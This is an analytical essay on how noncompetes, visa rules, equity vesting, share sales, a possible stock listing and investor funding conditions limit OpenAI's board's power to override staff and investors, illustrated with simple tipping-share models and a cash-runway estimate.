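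Google DeepMind has much of its research staff in London, where courts enforce a noncompete if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than necessary. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some staff there had six-month noncompetes and some senior researchers had year-long ones, during which Google kept paying them. Google told the outlet that it used noncompetes selectively. A researcher loses little money during a paid year off, but the field may advance by a generation of models before she returns.

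Noncompete rules in the United States still vary by state. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, voted in April 2024 to ban nearly all noncompetes. A federal judge in Texas blocked the rule that August, before it took effect, and the Commission dropped its appeal in September 2025. It now challenges employers' noncompetes case by case.

### November 2023 with a twelve-month noncompete

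Massachusetts, unlike California, allows noncompetes of up to twelve months. The employer must pay at least half of the employee's base salary during that time or agree on other compensation, and it can't enforce the noncompete against someone it dismissed without cause. If OpenAI had been in Boston, Altman might have been free to start at Microsoft the Monday after he was fired, while Greg Brockman and the researchers who resigned in protest might not have been.

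If OpenAI's staff had been bound by enforceable noncompete agreements, their threat to join the new Microsoft unit "imminently" would have failed, as would any threat to leave for Google DeepMind or xAI. OpenAI could have asked a court to block the moves and sued the new employer for inducing a breach of contract.

Even with noncompetes, employees could have threatened to stop work, because a noncompete doesn't oblige anyone to stay in their job. OpenAI would still have lost its staff within weeks.

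The number of employees who would have left depends on c. The employee in the earlier example had $5 million in equity, a $4 million offer and a moving cost of $0.5 million. If the offer covers four years, a year without work costs her $1 million. The last row below assumes that a year away from research also lowers her later pay by $1 million.

| Terms of leaving | c ($ million) | Value of leaving ($ million) | Tipping share |
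|---|---|---|---|
| Start at Microsoft at once | 0.5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Idle year, fully paid by Microsoft | 0.5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Idle year, unpaid | 1.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Idle year, unpaid, and skills go stale | 2.5 | 1.5 | 70% |

An unpaid noncompete would have made the walkout harder to start. At a tipping share of 70%, an employee would have had to believe that nearly three-quarters of the people who signed the letter would actually leave. But a rich employer could have removed this obstacle by paying people while they waited out the noncompete. On these invented figures, paying all 770 people for a year would have cost Microsoft $770 million, which is little compared with the billions it had already invested in OpenAI.

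Even then, the noncompete would have helped the directors by delaying the staff's return to the same work elsewhere. In the earlier example, the board's decision was worth 10, a walkout caused a loss of 10, and the decision's value (B′) fell to 2 if the staff regrouped at a rival. The board could hold out only if the probability of a walkout was below 56%. If a year's delay raised B′ to 6, that limit would rise to 71%.

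This gain shrinks if every lab has noncompetes, as they would if California allowed them. OpenAI would have needed to hire replacements from Google, Meta and Anthropic, whose researchers would also have had to wait a year. California's ban on noncompetes therefore gave the board its best chance of replacing staff, although it also let them leave more easily. If the delay in hiring raised the loss from 10 to 13, the limit would fall back to 59%, barely above where it started.

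Even if California enforced noncompetes, the directors would have struggled to use one. Suing hundreds of people they wanted back would have increased opposition to them, and nearly all the managers needed to gather evidence had signed the letter. They could have sued a few dozen key researchers instead, and that might have been enough.

### Costs that section 16600 does not remove

Section 16600 doesn't help someone whose right to live in the United States depends on her job. An employee on an H-1B visa, the usual work visa for engineers, generally has 60 days after leaving to find another sponsor or change her status. She can start a new job as soon as the employer has filed its petition. Someone on an O-1 visa, for people of extraordinary ability, has to wait until the government approves it. Employees on either visa may have to restart part of an application for permanent residence. These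 difficulties raise c, so staff on these visas would need more reassurance that others were leaving before they joined a walkout. Microsoft has long experience of sponsoring visas, but a company that Altman founded that weekend would not have had the staff to file hundreds of petitions.

The freedom to work for anyone is also less useful when few employers have enough computing capacity to use a researcher's skills. A handful of companies can restrict mobility between themselves without noncompetes. In 2010, the US Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe of having agreed not to recruit one another's employees, while section 16600, which voids most noncompetes, was in force. The four companies later paid $415 million to settle a claim by some 64,000 workers. OpenAI's staff were lucky that several well-equipped companies were bidding for them at once.

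Section 16600, which dates from 1872, also cannot explain why staff threatened a walkout in 2023 and not at other times. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI under the same law, and the board did not reverse any decisions in response. The law makes leaving easier for each person, but people who leave together also have to agree on where to go and trust one another to follow through.

Acting together also carries legal risks. Federal labour law protects employees from dismissal for jointly protesting about pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. That protection may not cover a protest over who should be chief executive, and it doesn't cover managers at all. The senior people whose signatures mattered most were therefore the ones OpenAI could most safely have dismissed for signing the letter.

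## How equity ties staff to the company or frees them

California law lets OpenAI researchers join a rival lab immediately, but the rival does not have to replace the equity they forfeit by leaving. Because OpenAI pays its staff largely in equity, this can be by far the biggest cost of leaving. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman has no equity and a salary of $76,000. When nearly all the staff threatened to follow him in 2023, most of them therefore had more to lose financially by leaving than he did.

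Unvested equity makes it costly for an employee to leave. Once the equity vests, it no longer gives her that reason to stay, but as long as she can't sell it, she has a reason to fight any decision that lowers the company's value. Cash from equity she has already sold makes it easier to afford to resign, and also easier to defy colleagues who want her to resign with them.

### Vested and unvested equity in the employee's choice

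The earlier model assumed that a leaver loses all her equity. Now let V be the value of her vested equity and U the value of her unvested equity if everyone stays. If a share q of her colleagues leaves and both fall in proportion, staying is worth (V + U)(1 − q). Leaving is worth V(1 − q) + M − c, where M is the outside offer and c the cost of moving. V(1 − q) is in both sums and cancels out, so she does better by leaving if

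M − c > U(1 − q)

and her tipping share is

1 − (M − c)/U

An employee with a $4 million offer, a moving cost of $0.5 million and $5 million of unvested equity has a tipping share of 30%, the same as before. With $10 million of unvested equity, her tipping share rises to 65%. With less than $3.5 million, she gains by leaving even if nobody else does.

Her vested equity doesn't affect this comparison, but it still affects what she thinks of the board's decision. If the board dismisses the chief executive and the company's value falls by 20%, all her equity, vested and unvested, loses 20% of its value, even if nobody resigns. The table shows a hypothetical $10 million grant that vests evenly over four years, assuming that the share price is steady until the dismissal and that she sells nothing.

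| Time since the grant | Vested ($ million) | Unvested ($ million) | Tipping share before the dismissal | Loss from a 20% fall in value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 65% | 2 |
| One year | 2.5 | 7.5 | 53% | 2 |
| Two years | 5 | 5 | 30% | 2 |
| Three years | 7.5 | 2.5 | 0% | 2 |

She has the same $2 million reason to oppose the dismissal throughout, but the grant gives her less reason to stay each year. With a $20 million grant, the same fall in value would cost her $4 million, and her tipping share on the first day would be 82.5%. A larger grant can therefore give an employee a stronger motive to threaten to leave while making her less willing to do it.

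Directors can learn from a letter threatening resignations how many people oppose their decision, but not how many would lose money by quitting. The company's equity records would be a better guide, since they show what each signatory would forfeit.

Vested equity also makes a walkout more expensive for the staff as a group. After two years, the employee in the table has $10 million in equity. If everyone leaves, she ends up with $3.5 million and worthless shares.

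### What cash changes

The formula leaves out money the employee already has in the bank, because she keeps it whether she stays or goes. Those savings matter when she cares about something besides money, or when she doesn't know what her colleagues will do.

An employee who resigns on principle might forfeit $5 million in unvested equity. That is about nine-tenths of her wealth if her only other asset is $0.5 million in savings, but a seventh if she has already sold $30 million of shares.

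Cash can also keep people in their jobs. Suppose an employee has $10 million in unvested equity and a job offer worth $3.5 million. She thinks there is an even chance that everyone else will leave and make her equity worthless, so staying is worth $5 million on average. If she has only $0.5 million in savings, she may still leave, because those savings could be all she has left if she stays. If each doubling of her wealth matters equally to her (a common assumption in economics), staying is worth the same to her as a certain $1.8 million, so she takes the offer. With $30 million in savings, staying is worth $4.6 million to her, so she stays.

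So a board whose employees are rich should worry less about a panic and more about employees who think it has done something wrong.

### Profit participation units and the exit papers

The cap on profit participation units could in theory have made staff less worried about a decision that hurt the company, because someone whose units are close to the maximum loses little if the company grows somewhat less. This probably did not help the directors in November 2023, when OpenAI was losing money and most of the staff had joined too recently for their units to be anywhere near a cap.

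Perhaps more importantly, departing staff could lose all their vested units if they refused to sign an agreement never to criticise OpenAI, or signed it and then broke it. The agreement even forbade them to acknowledge that it existed. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024), an investigation for the news site Vox, revealed these terms in May 2024.

Over the following days, leaked documents showed that a separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of legal claims if they wanted to keep their vested units. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer of exit terms expired after seven days, leaving little time to find a lawyer and understand a complicated contract. Business Insider describes incorporation papers from April 2023, signed by Altman, that gave the holding company for staff equity very broad power to take that equity back.

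OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and never would. Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He admitted the exit papers had contained a provision for cancelling it, but said he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. His signature on the 2023 papers makes it harder to believe he didn't know, though chief executives sign long documents they haven't read closely. Later that month OpenAI told former employees they would keep their vested units whether or not they had signed. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard exit papers.

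A threat to vested equity is easy to add to the model. If k is the share of her vested equity that an employee would lose by leaving, the tipping share becomes

1 − (M − c)/(U + kV)

For someone with $5 million vested and $5 million unvested:

| Share of vested equity lost by leaving (k) | Tipping share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 100% | 65% |

If the company can cancel all of an employee's vested equity, that equity ties them to the company as firmly as unvested equity does. But most leavers could sign the exit papers and keep their units, so someone moving quietly to another lab stood to lose almost nothing. Anyone who wanted to criticise OpenAI after leaving stood to lose all their vested equity, and Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his so that he could speak freely.

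In November 2023, the directors could in principle have threatened the vested units of anyone who joined Microsoft, because they controlled the holding company through the nonprofit. On the figures above, a believable threat would have raised the tipping share from 30% to 65%. But it might well have backfired with an angry workforce, because even employees who didn't much care about Altman would have had a grievance about their own money. A California employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider, and OpenAI would have had to defend it in court against hundreds of people. The power also didn't deter staff who were unaware of it, and many seem to have learned of the terms only when they left.

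OpenAI reduced the board's formal authority by renouncing the power, but the board lost little in practice. If the board tried to revive the threat now, it would have to explain away a written promise and its chief executive's public statement.

OpenAI could also penalise leavers less openly, because it decided who could take part in its tender offers, and equity in a private company is worth less to someone who can't sell it. Its earlier rules made it harder for former employees to sell and penalised those who had joined competitors, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*. If an employee thought that being less able to sell made her vested equity worth 20% less, her tipping share rose from 30% to 42%.

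OpenAI relaxed these rules in June 2024 and said that current and former staff could take part equally. In the sale that followed, however, current staff could each sell up to $10 million, while former staff were guaranteed only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell. Goldman notes that the Anthropic founders who had left OpenAI in 2021 still seemed to qualify, so even starting a direct competitor no longer shut someone out. The change made leaving cheaper for everyone with vested equity, so it probably limited the board's power more than the withdrawal of the exit papers did.

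### Shares without a cap

The ordinary shares that replaced the units in October 2025 have no cap on profits. This could have mattered for the oldest equity, because the first investors' profits had been limited to a hundredfold. Early holders saw their stakes rise more than that in seven years, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting. Greg Brockman testified that his shares were worth about $30 billion, so a board decision that took 10% off the company's value would cost him about $3 billion.

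The conversion gave newer staff more to lose by leaving, and everyone more to lose from a fall in the company's value. On balance, it probably tightened the limit on the board's power. The people with the most to gain from removing the cap were those whose equity had grown most, and by then most of it would have vested. They keep that equity if they leave, so it gives them a strong motive to resist the board but no reason to stay.

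### The share sales since 2024

*OpenAI-Aktie* (Walter, 2026), a German report on the latest share sale, lists three large sales since late 2024. An earlier sale was about to take place when the board dismissed Altman in 2023.

| Sale | Amount | Company valuation | Buyers | Who could sell | Individual limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (open until late December) | $1.5 billion | $157 billion | SoftBank | About 400 current and former staff with grants more than two years old | $10 million |
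| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | SoftBank, Thrive Capital and other investors | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years | $30 million |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff | Not disclosed |

The amount for 2024 is slightly uncertain. Goldman reported that SoftBank would buy up to $1.6 billion of the $2 billion in shares that staff were entitled to sell.

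OpenAI had more than 2,000 employees in December 2024, so the two-year rule excluded at least four in five of them. The rule's effect is probably still large, because more than half of the company's roughly 4,500 current staff must have joined since then. If the rule applied in August 2026, most of the staff could not sell anything. Their equity is mostly unvested, which ties them to the company more than any new rule could.

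The employees who can sell their shares have been there longest. They have more vested equity, often more cash, and probably more knowledge that would be hard to replace. Equity ties are therefore weakest among the people whose departure would do the most damage, which makes a walkout harder for the board to resist.

In October 2025, about 75 people each sold the maximum of $30 million of shares, according to The Decoder. They were at most an eighth of the more than 600 sellers but received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total. OpenAI had tripled the individual limit that autumn because investors asked it to. Those 75 people could now afford to resign on principle, even without counting the shares they kept.

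Some staff sold less than they could have. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) reported a planned sale of about $6 billion, which OpenAI later enlarged to $10.3 billion, according to *OpenAI Upsizes Employee Share Sale to $10.3 Billion at $500 Billion Valuation* (Particle.news). Staff sold about two-thirds of that amount. Some had reached their individual limit, but others must have preferred to keep their shares. That choice looked right by March 2026, when investors valued the company at $730 billion before adding new money, 46% more than in October.

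Employees who turn down cash for their shares because they expect the price to rise will object strongly to a decision that might stop it from rising. The shares they keep are a rough measure of how much of their wealth still depends on the company's success.

Wilson (2026) reported in June, in *AI liquidity*, that OpenAI had held at least eight share sales in five years and paid employees more than $9 billion through them. With the August sale, the total is about $16 billion. Completed sales mostly give the board more room to act when staff are motivated by money, since people who have cashed out lose less if the company's value falls, but less room when staff are motivated by conviction.

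A pending share sale further limits the board's power, whether equity ties staff to the company or frees them to leave. Employees with vested shares have the most to lose from a scandal just before the sale and the least just after it. The directors dismissed Altman in 2023 while a sale was pending, which was close to the worst possible time for them to act.

In the August 2026 sale, unlike the earlier ones, OpenAI bought the shares itself, as Mint reports. In 2023 the directors could not promise that Thrive would go ahead with its purchase. With OpenAI as the buyer, the board could dismiss a chief executive and guarantee the sale at the agreed price in the same announcement, which would help it against a walkout. But $7 billion is a lot of cash for a company that spends far more than it earns, and directors who overpaid for shares after a crisis might have to defend the decision to other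 stockholders. The promise would help most if the directors had already set the money aside.

### Vesting rules, bonuses and larger grants

Technology companies usually make new employees wait a year before any of their equity vests. OpenAI cut this wait, or vesting cliff, to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending the wait entirely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before any of their equity vested.

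Removing the one-year cliff makes it easier for new employees to leave. Suppose a new engineer has a $6 million grant that vests monthly over four years, and she considers leaving after 11 months. With the cliff, she would lose the whole grant, and her tipping share would be 42%. Without it, she would keep almost $1.4 million, and her tipping share would be 24%. She would also keep that amount if she were dismissed, so the board has less to threaten her with if she signs a letter. This lowers the ceiling on the board's power only slightly, because the difference disappears after a year and new staff are rarely the hardest to replace.

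A bonus can tie an employee to the company or free her to leave, depending on its terms. In August 2025, after a summer in which Meta had been hiring its researchers, OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to its research and engineering teams. Some people received several million dollars each, according to CTech. A bonus that an employee gets only if she stays adds to her unvested pay. An extra $2 million on those terms would raise the tipping share in the main example from 30% to 50%. A bonus that she gets at once and can keep makes it easier for her to leave, as a share sale does.

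OpenAI's stock pay has also become unusually large, averaging $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 people in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Fortune. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts it at 46.2% of revenue, compared with an average of about 6% at 18 technology companies. A $6 million grant that vests over four years is worth $1.5 million a year, so the hypothetical $5 million in the earlier example is close to what an ordinary OpenAI employee might have.

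The leading researchers get much more than the average, and they are the people rivals want. For every extra dollar in an outside offer, OpenAI has to add $1.43 of unvested equity to keep the tipping share at 30%, or $2.86 to keep it at 65%. The rival can also choose whom to approach, while OpenAI has to guess who that will be or pay everyone.

Equity grants averaging $1.5 million for 4,000 people come to $6 billion a year, and existing stockholders bear that cost through dilution. The Foundation owns about 22.5% of the company, so it in effect pays about $1.35 billion of the total. This helps retain staff who might threaten to leave over a decision by the Foundation's own directors.

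New grants raise the ceiling while they are unvested, and so does a rising share price. An employee with $5 million unvested in October 2025 would have had $7.3 million at the March 2026 price, ignoring any vesting in between, and her tipping share would have risen from 30% to 52%. A falling price has the opposite effect. A board is most likely to face a walkout when something has gone badly wrong, which is also when its staff's unvested equity is worth least.

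### What a stock market listing would change

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft papers for a listing but had not decided when to go ahead (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Mint reported that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, wanted to wait until 2027, while Altman leaned towards September 2026. Altman later ruled out a 2026 listing, citing concerns about timing and AI safety, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Employee Stock Compensation*. The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales from* reports that Brockman said in November he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027.

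Anthropic priced its shares for a Nasdaq listing in November 2026, and its terms are the closest guide to what OpenAI's staff might face. Companies that list usually impose a lock-up, a period in which insiders may not sell. Anthropic's employees can sell 10% of their shares on the first day and another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, or 60 for many of them.

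If OpenAI adopted the same terms, an employee with $5 million in vested shares could sell $500,000 worth on the first day but would have to hold the rest until the first results came out. During those weeks, staff would have more to lose from a board decision than at almost any other time, because they would have large holdings with a public price that they couldn't yet sell. A board that expects to use its power over the chief executive would do better to act well before a listing or well after the lock-up.

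A daily share price would also change how a crisis unfolds. In November 2023, employees had to guess how Altman's dismissal had affected the value of their units, and they learned about the buyers' intentions from leaks. At a listed company, they would see the market's estimate within minutes and know that their colleagues had seen it too. A 30% fall could start a walkout faster than any letter. But a small fall would help the board, because employees would struggle to persuade colleagues that the dismissal would destroy the company if investors expected little lasting damage.

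Once staff can sell freely, they no longer depend on the company to arrange a tender offer, and those who leave can sell on the same terms as those who stay. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* reports that Anthropic's staged release of shares covers both current and former employees. A similar rule at OpenAI would end the preference it gave current staff in 2024. Employees who sell and invest elsewhere also have less reason to fight the board over the share price. Anthropic's pre-set plans would slow such sales, because an employee can't rush to sell after a dismissal.

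During the lock-up, a listing would reduce the board's power to override staff. After the lock-up, it would probably give the board more power to override staff who are defending their wealth, but less to override those who object on principle. The first group is likely to be larger because stock makes up so much of the pay at OpenAI.

OpenAI's delay also makes its equity less attractive to employees while Anthropic's shares have a market price. An employee may prefer $4 million in shares that she can value every day to a somewhat larger sum in shares she can't sell. If she discounts her $5 million in unvested OpenAI equity by 20% for that reason, her tipping share falls from 30% to 12.5%. Regular tender offers reduce the discount, but not for employees who have to wait two years to take part.

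### Whether people leave once they can sell

The best evidence comes from older companies. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared American firms that listed with firms that had filed to list and then withdrew. Many withdrew because the stock market happened to fall in the weeks after they filed, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Skilled inventors left the listed firms in greater numbers, and those who stayed produced less valuable patents. The listed firms also attracted new inventors.

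This fits the idea that people leave once they can cash out, but going public also changes the work. Managers who answer to public shareholders may prefer safer projects, and an inventor might leave for that reason even if she had sold none of her shares.

Specialists in pay and personnel management usually think share sales help to keep staff. Employees at private companies may owe tax on stock they can't yet sell, and they grow frustrated with wealth they can't spend. Wilson quotes Javier Avalos, who runs the data firm Caplight, on the "pressure to provide liquidity" once staff have fully vested. An employee in that position might leave for an employer who pays in cash, so a sale could keep her at OpenAI for longer. This is compatible with Bernstein's result if selling part of her equity relieves the pressure, while being free to sell all of it removes her reason to stay.

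There seem to be no public figures on how many OpenAI employees left after selling shares. The two-year rule would let OpenAI study this fairly easily with its own records. In October 2025, an employee with 25 months' service could sell up to $30 million in vested shares, while an otherwise similar colleague with 23 months could sell none. If employees just over the two-year mark resigned noticeably more often in the following year than those just under it, OpenAI would know that the sales were making staff more likely to leave.

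## Investors: money already paid and money still needed

OpenAI loses an employee's work when she resigns, but it loses no money when an investor sells its shares. The buyer pays the seller, and OpenAI keeps what the investor originally paid in.

An unhappy shareholder can still hurt the company, but will share in the loss. A shareholder with 10% of a company worth $1.25 trillion loses $5 billion if its public campaign against the board lowers the company's value by 4%.

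An investor gets more power from money it has not yet paid than from money it has. It can refuse to pay, delay or set a condition, giving up only the profit it might have made, while the company may already have ordered chips counting on the money.

Existing shareholders are less free than newcomers to refuse OpenAI more money, because refusing could lower the value of shares they already own. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, was due to have invested about $65 billion in OpenAI by October 2026, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). If its shares were worth only what it had paid, and its refusal to invest another $10 billion cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, SoftBank would lose $6.5 billion, while a newcomer who refused would lose nothing.

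OpenAI struggled to complete a funding round in late 2026. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) cites a financial adviser who told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. This is only one adviser's account, but it suggests that investors can be easier to press for more money once they have already invested.

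### Rounds that depended on the restructuring

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. The money would become debt if OpenAI did not turn itself into a for-profit business within two years, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. At the time of the round, insider.gr's *OpenAI* described the term as a right to withdraw the money. The two descriptions differ because a lender may wait years for repayment, but under either, OpenAI would have owed investors money that they could not otherwise have got back.

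In the spring of 2025, SoftBank and its partners made a much larger commitment of up to $40 billion, at a valuation of $300 billion. About $10 billion was to come first and the rest at the end of the year. According to press reports at the time, the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December 2025. Together with the $6.6 billion from 2024, $26.6 billion therefore depended on the restructuring, about twice OpenAI's revenue for 2025.

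These terms were probably a weaker threat by the time OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, because its valuation had risen to $500 billion. Ignoring dilution, the stake investors bought for $6.6 billion in 2024 was now worth about $21 billion, and few would have exchanged it for a $6.6 billion debt. SoftBank could still buy at the spring price, so cutting its commitment by $20 billion would have cost it about $13 billion in paper profit.

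But buyers at $500 billion presumably expected the restructuring to go through. If it had failed and the price had fallen, the investors might well have wanted their money back. A condition of this kind is worth most to investors after things have gone wrong, so a board that makes an unpopular decision should expect them to invoke terms that looked harmless while the share price was rising.

### Investors and the attorneys general

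OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company explained the plan by saying that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" (quoted in Engadget).

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Bret Taylor, the chairman, attributed the decision to civic leaders and to talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The investors' deadlines still applied, and Microsoft had not yet approved the new plan.

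Investors wanted shares without a cap on profits, and the attorneys general wanted a charity in charge. These demands were mostly compatible because a special class of stock could give the charity control without restoring the cap. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, told Engadget that the nonprofit could keep control by holding a class that elected most of the directors. The Class N shares elect every director. The demands would have conflicted if investors had also insisted on electing the board.

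If OpenAI had been forced to choose between its investors and the attorneys general, it would probably have disappointed the investors. Investors could reduce their funding or take it back, but the attorneys general could go to court to stop the restructuring, and then OpenAI would have missed the investors' conditions anyway. The investors' deadlines may have helped the attorneys general, because OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars if the talks ran past December, while the two states had no deadline.

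The investors' terms shaped the restructuring, mainly by making OpenAI carry it out quickly and remove the profit cap. They did not end the nonprofit's control, which was the change in the original plan that would have affected the board's power most.

### The $122 billion round

OpenAI raised much more in March 2026. Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) describes the $122 billion as "committed capital", which is not the same as money in the bank. The three largest commitments were:

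- Amazon: $50 billion, of which $15 billion came first and $35 billion depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching artificial general intelligence, broadly an AI that can do most of what people can
- Nvidia: $30 billion, with no public timetable that would show whether it is paying in stages
- SoftBank: $30 billion, apparently in instalments, since The Decoder was still describing its total as due to rise by October.

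The Amazon condition comes from a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round* (the headline's $157 billion is in Singapore dollars). Under that condition, OpenAI could count on at most $87 billion without listing or reaching artificial general intelligence. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing capacity or chips, which they could withhold as well as money.

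Amazon's condition makes it costly for OpenAI to delay a listing, whereas the earlier conditions concern who controls the company. OpenAI has delayed anyway. In June 2026 the New York Times reported that advisers had given Sam Altman a choice between listing that year at a lower valuation and waiting until 2027 for $1 trillion. He called anything below $1 trillion a "nonstarter" (Financial Express, *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027*, 2026). In September he gave a different reason, saying the company would not rush to list until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Marketplace, *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy*, 2026).

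The worry about price came first, so safety is probably not the whole explanation, though the summer's security incidents gave him new reasons for caution. Either way, a condition worth $35 billion did not bring the listing forward, and SoftBank could not force a listing. Its shares fell 13% in a day on the June report.

### The round that shrank

By late September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. But by 6 November investors had wired only about $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and the round was expected to total at most $20 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. CNBC put the November figure at $15 billion, but the Financial Times still reported about $11 billion on 1 December. By then OpenAI had extended the deadline for investors to join, according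 to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

Part of the trouble came from outside OpenAI. AI shares had generally fallen, and investors worried that the results of the American midterm elections would make data centres harder to build. Anthropic's listing in November also gave them a public price to compare with OpenAI's. Anthropic was trading at $1.4 trillion, and its operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, compared with about $13.5 billion for OpenAI. An investor in both companies said they "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another" (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*).

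Some backers were also irritated that OpenAI had presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*. Their complaint was as much about how OpenAI treated them as about money, but investors who feel badly treated in one round may ask for more in the next.

The cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion took about $34 billion off the paper value of the Foundation's 22.5% stake. The company was still valued at nearly 50% more than in March. The investors seem to have used their bargaining power to get a lower price rather than a say in who runs OpenAI. No account of the round mentions a demand for a board seat or a promise about the chief executive.

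The investors may have had no disagreement with the leadership serious enough to fight over. Even an investor who supplied the full $20 billion at this valuation would own only about 1.6% of the company, and would be a small shareholder making a large request. But if the board dismissed the chief executive during a funding round, the same investors could make their money conditional on the outcome.

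### How long OpenAI could run without a new round

OpenAI expects to spend far more than it earns for years. In a July presentation to investors, which the Financial Times reported in September, it forecast $840 billion in revenue from 2026 to 2030. It planned to spend $856 billion on computing and infrastructure and $262 billion on everything else over the same period, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. That leaves a shortfall of $278 billion, more than twice what investors promised in the record funding round of March 2026.

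Later forecasts for the first two years are worse than OpenAI once hoped. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than an earlier forecast, and $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 forecast assumes that revenue triples, from $35 billion to $105 billion.

Operating losses are a poor substitute for these figures because they can include stock pay, which uses no cash. Excluding $2.6 billion of stock pay reduces the third-quarter loss from $13.5 billion to $10.9 billion. That is close to a quarter of the year's expected cash burn of $45 billion, which makes that estimate more believable.

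The calculation below starts on 30 September 2026 and assumes the following:

- OpenAI had $100 billion in cash. People familiar with its finances put the figure at over $100 billion, according to 界面's *OpenAI据悉预计今年现金消耗将飙升至450亿美元，远高于年初预期* (2026), a Chinese business news report.
- It burns a quarter of the year's $45 billion between October and December, and $40 billion in 2027.
- The July total of $278 billion still holds, and OpenAI burns the remaining $193 billion evenly from 2028 to 2030, at about $5.4 billion a month.
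- It receives the $11 billion from November but nothing more from investors, including Amazon's $35 billion.
- It borrows nothing, makes no cuts and spends its last dollar.

On these assumptions, OpenAI has about $100 billion left at the end of 2026 and $60 billion at the end of 2027. The money runs out in early December 2028, two years after the Financial Times described the unfinished round.

| Change to the assumptions | Cash runs out | Months from 1 December 2026 |
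|---|---|---|
| None | Early December 2028 | 24 |
| The other $9 billion of the round arrives, and OpenAI draws a $4.7 billion credit line | Late February 2029 | 27 |
| OpenAI keeps $20 billion in reserve | Mid-August 2028 | 20 |
| Revenue only doubles in 2027, spending stays as planned, and the extra shortfall continues | End of March 2028 | 16 |

The Paypers' *OpenAI closes USD 122 billion funding round at USD 852 billion valuation* reported in the spring that OpenAI had a credit line it had not used. If cash burn overshot by 80% in 2027 and 2028, as it did in 2026, the money would also last about 16 months.

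The least reliable number here is the opening $100 billion, which comes from a second-hand report. An error of $10 billion in either direction would move the date by about two months. The Financial Times reported that the March money would run out by 2028, which is consistent with this result, but its figure came from the same July forecast.

Two years is much longer than the directors took in November 2023, when they agreed to take Altman back the day after the staff's letter became public. Investors who refused to fund the next round could not force the board to reverse a decision within a week, or even a year. Employees could make OpenAI's plans unworkable within days, before the lack of new funding mattered.

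The investors' threat would take effect earlier than the table implies. The autumn round was still unfinished after more than two months, so a prudent finance chief would want to start raising money perhaps a year before the company ran out. Chip suppliers might ask for payment in advance if they doubted the next round would succeed. OpenAI also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing an expensive replacement for equity.

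The board could also reduce the amount of money OpenAI needs from investors. To break even in 2027, OpenAI would have to cut its planned cash spending by about 28%, from $145 billion to $105 billion, without losing any revenue. That would be painful, and perhaps impossible if contracts committed it to the spending. But OpenAI needs investors largely because it plans to grow very fast, and a board that dismissed a chief executive for moving too fast might be willing to give up some of that growth. The board would also have to accept OpenAI falling behind its rivals, which would keep spending.

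### What shareholders gained in October 2025

The votes that investors gained in the recapitalization can help remove a director but not elect one. If investors are unhappy with the chief executive, they therefore can't replace the directors who support him, as they could in an ordinary company, and can only try to persuade those directors.

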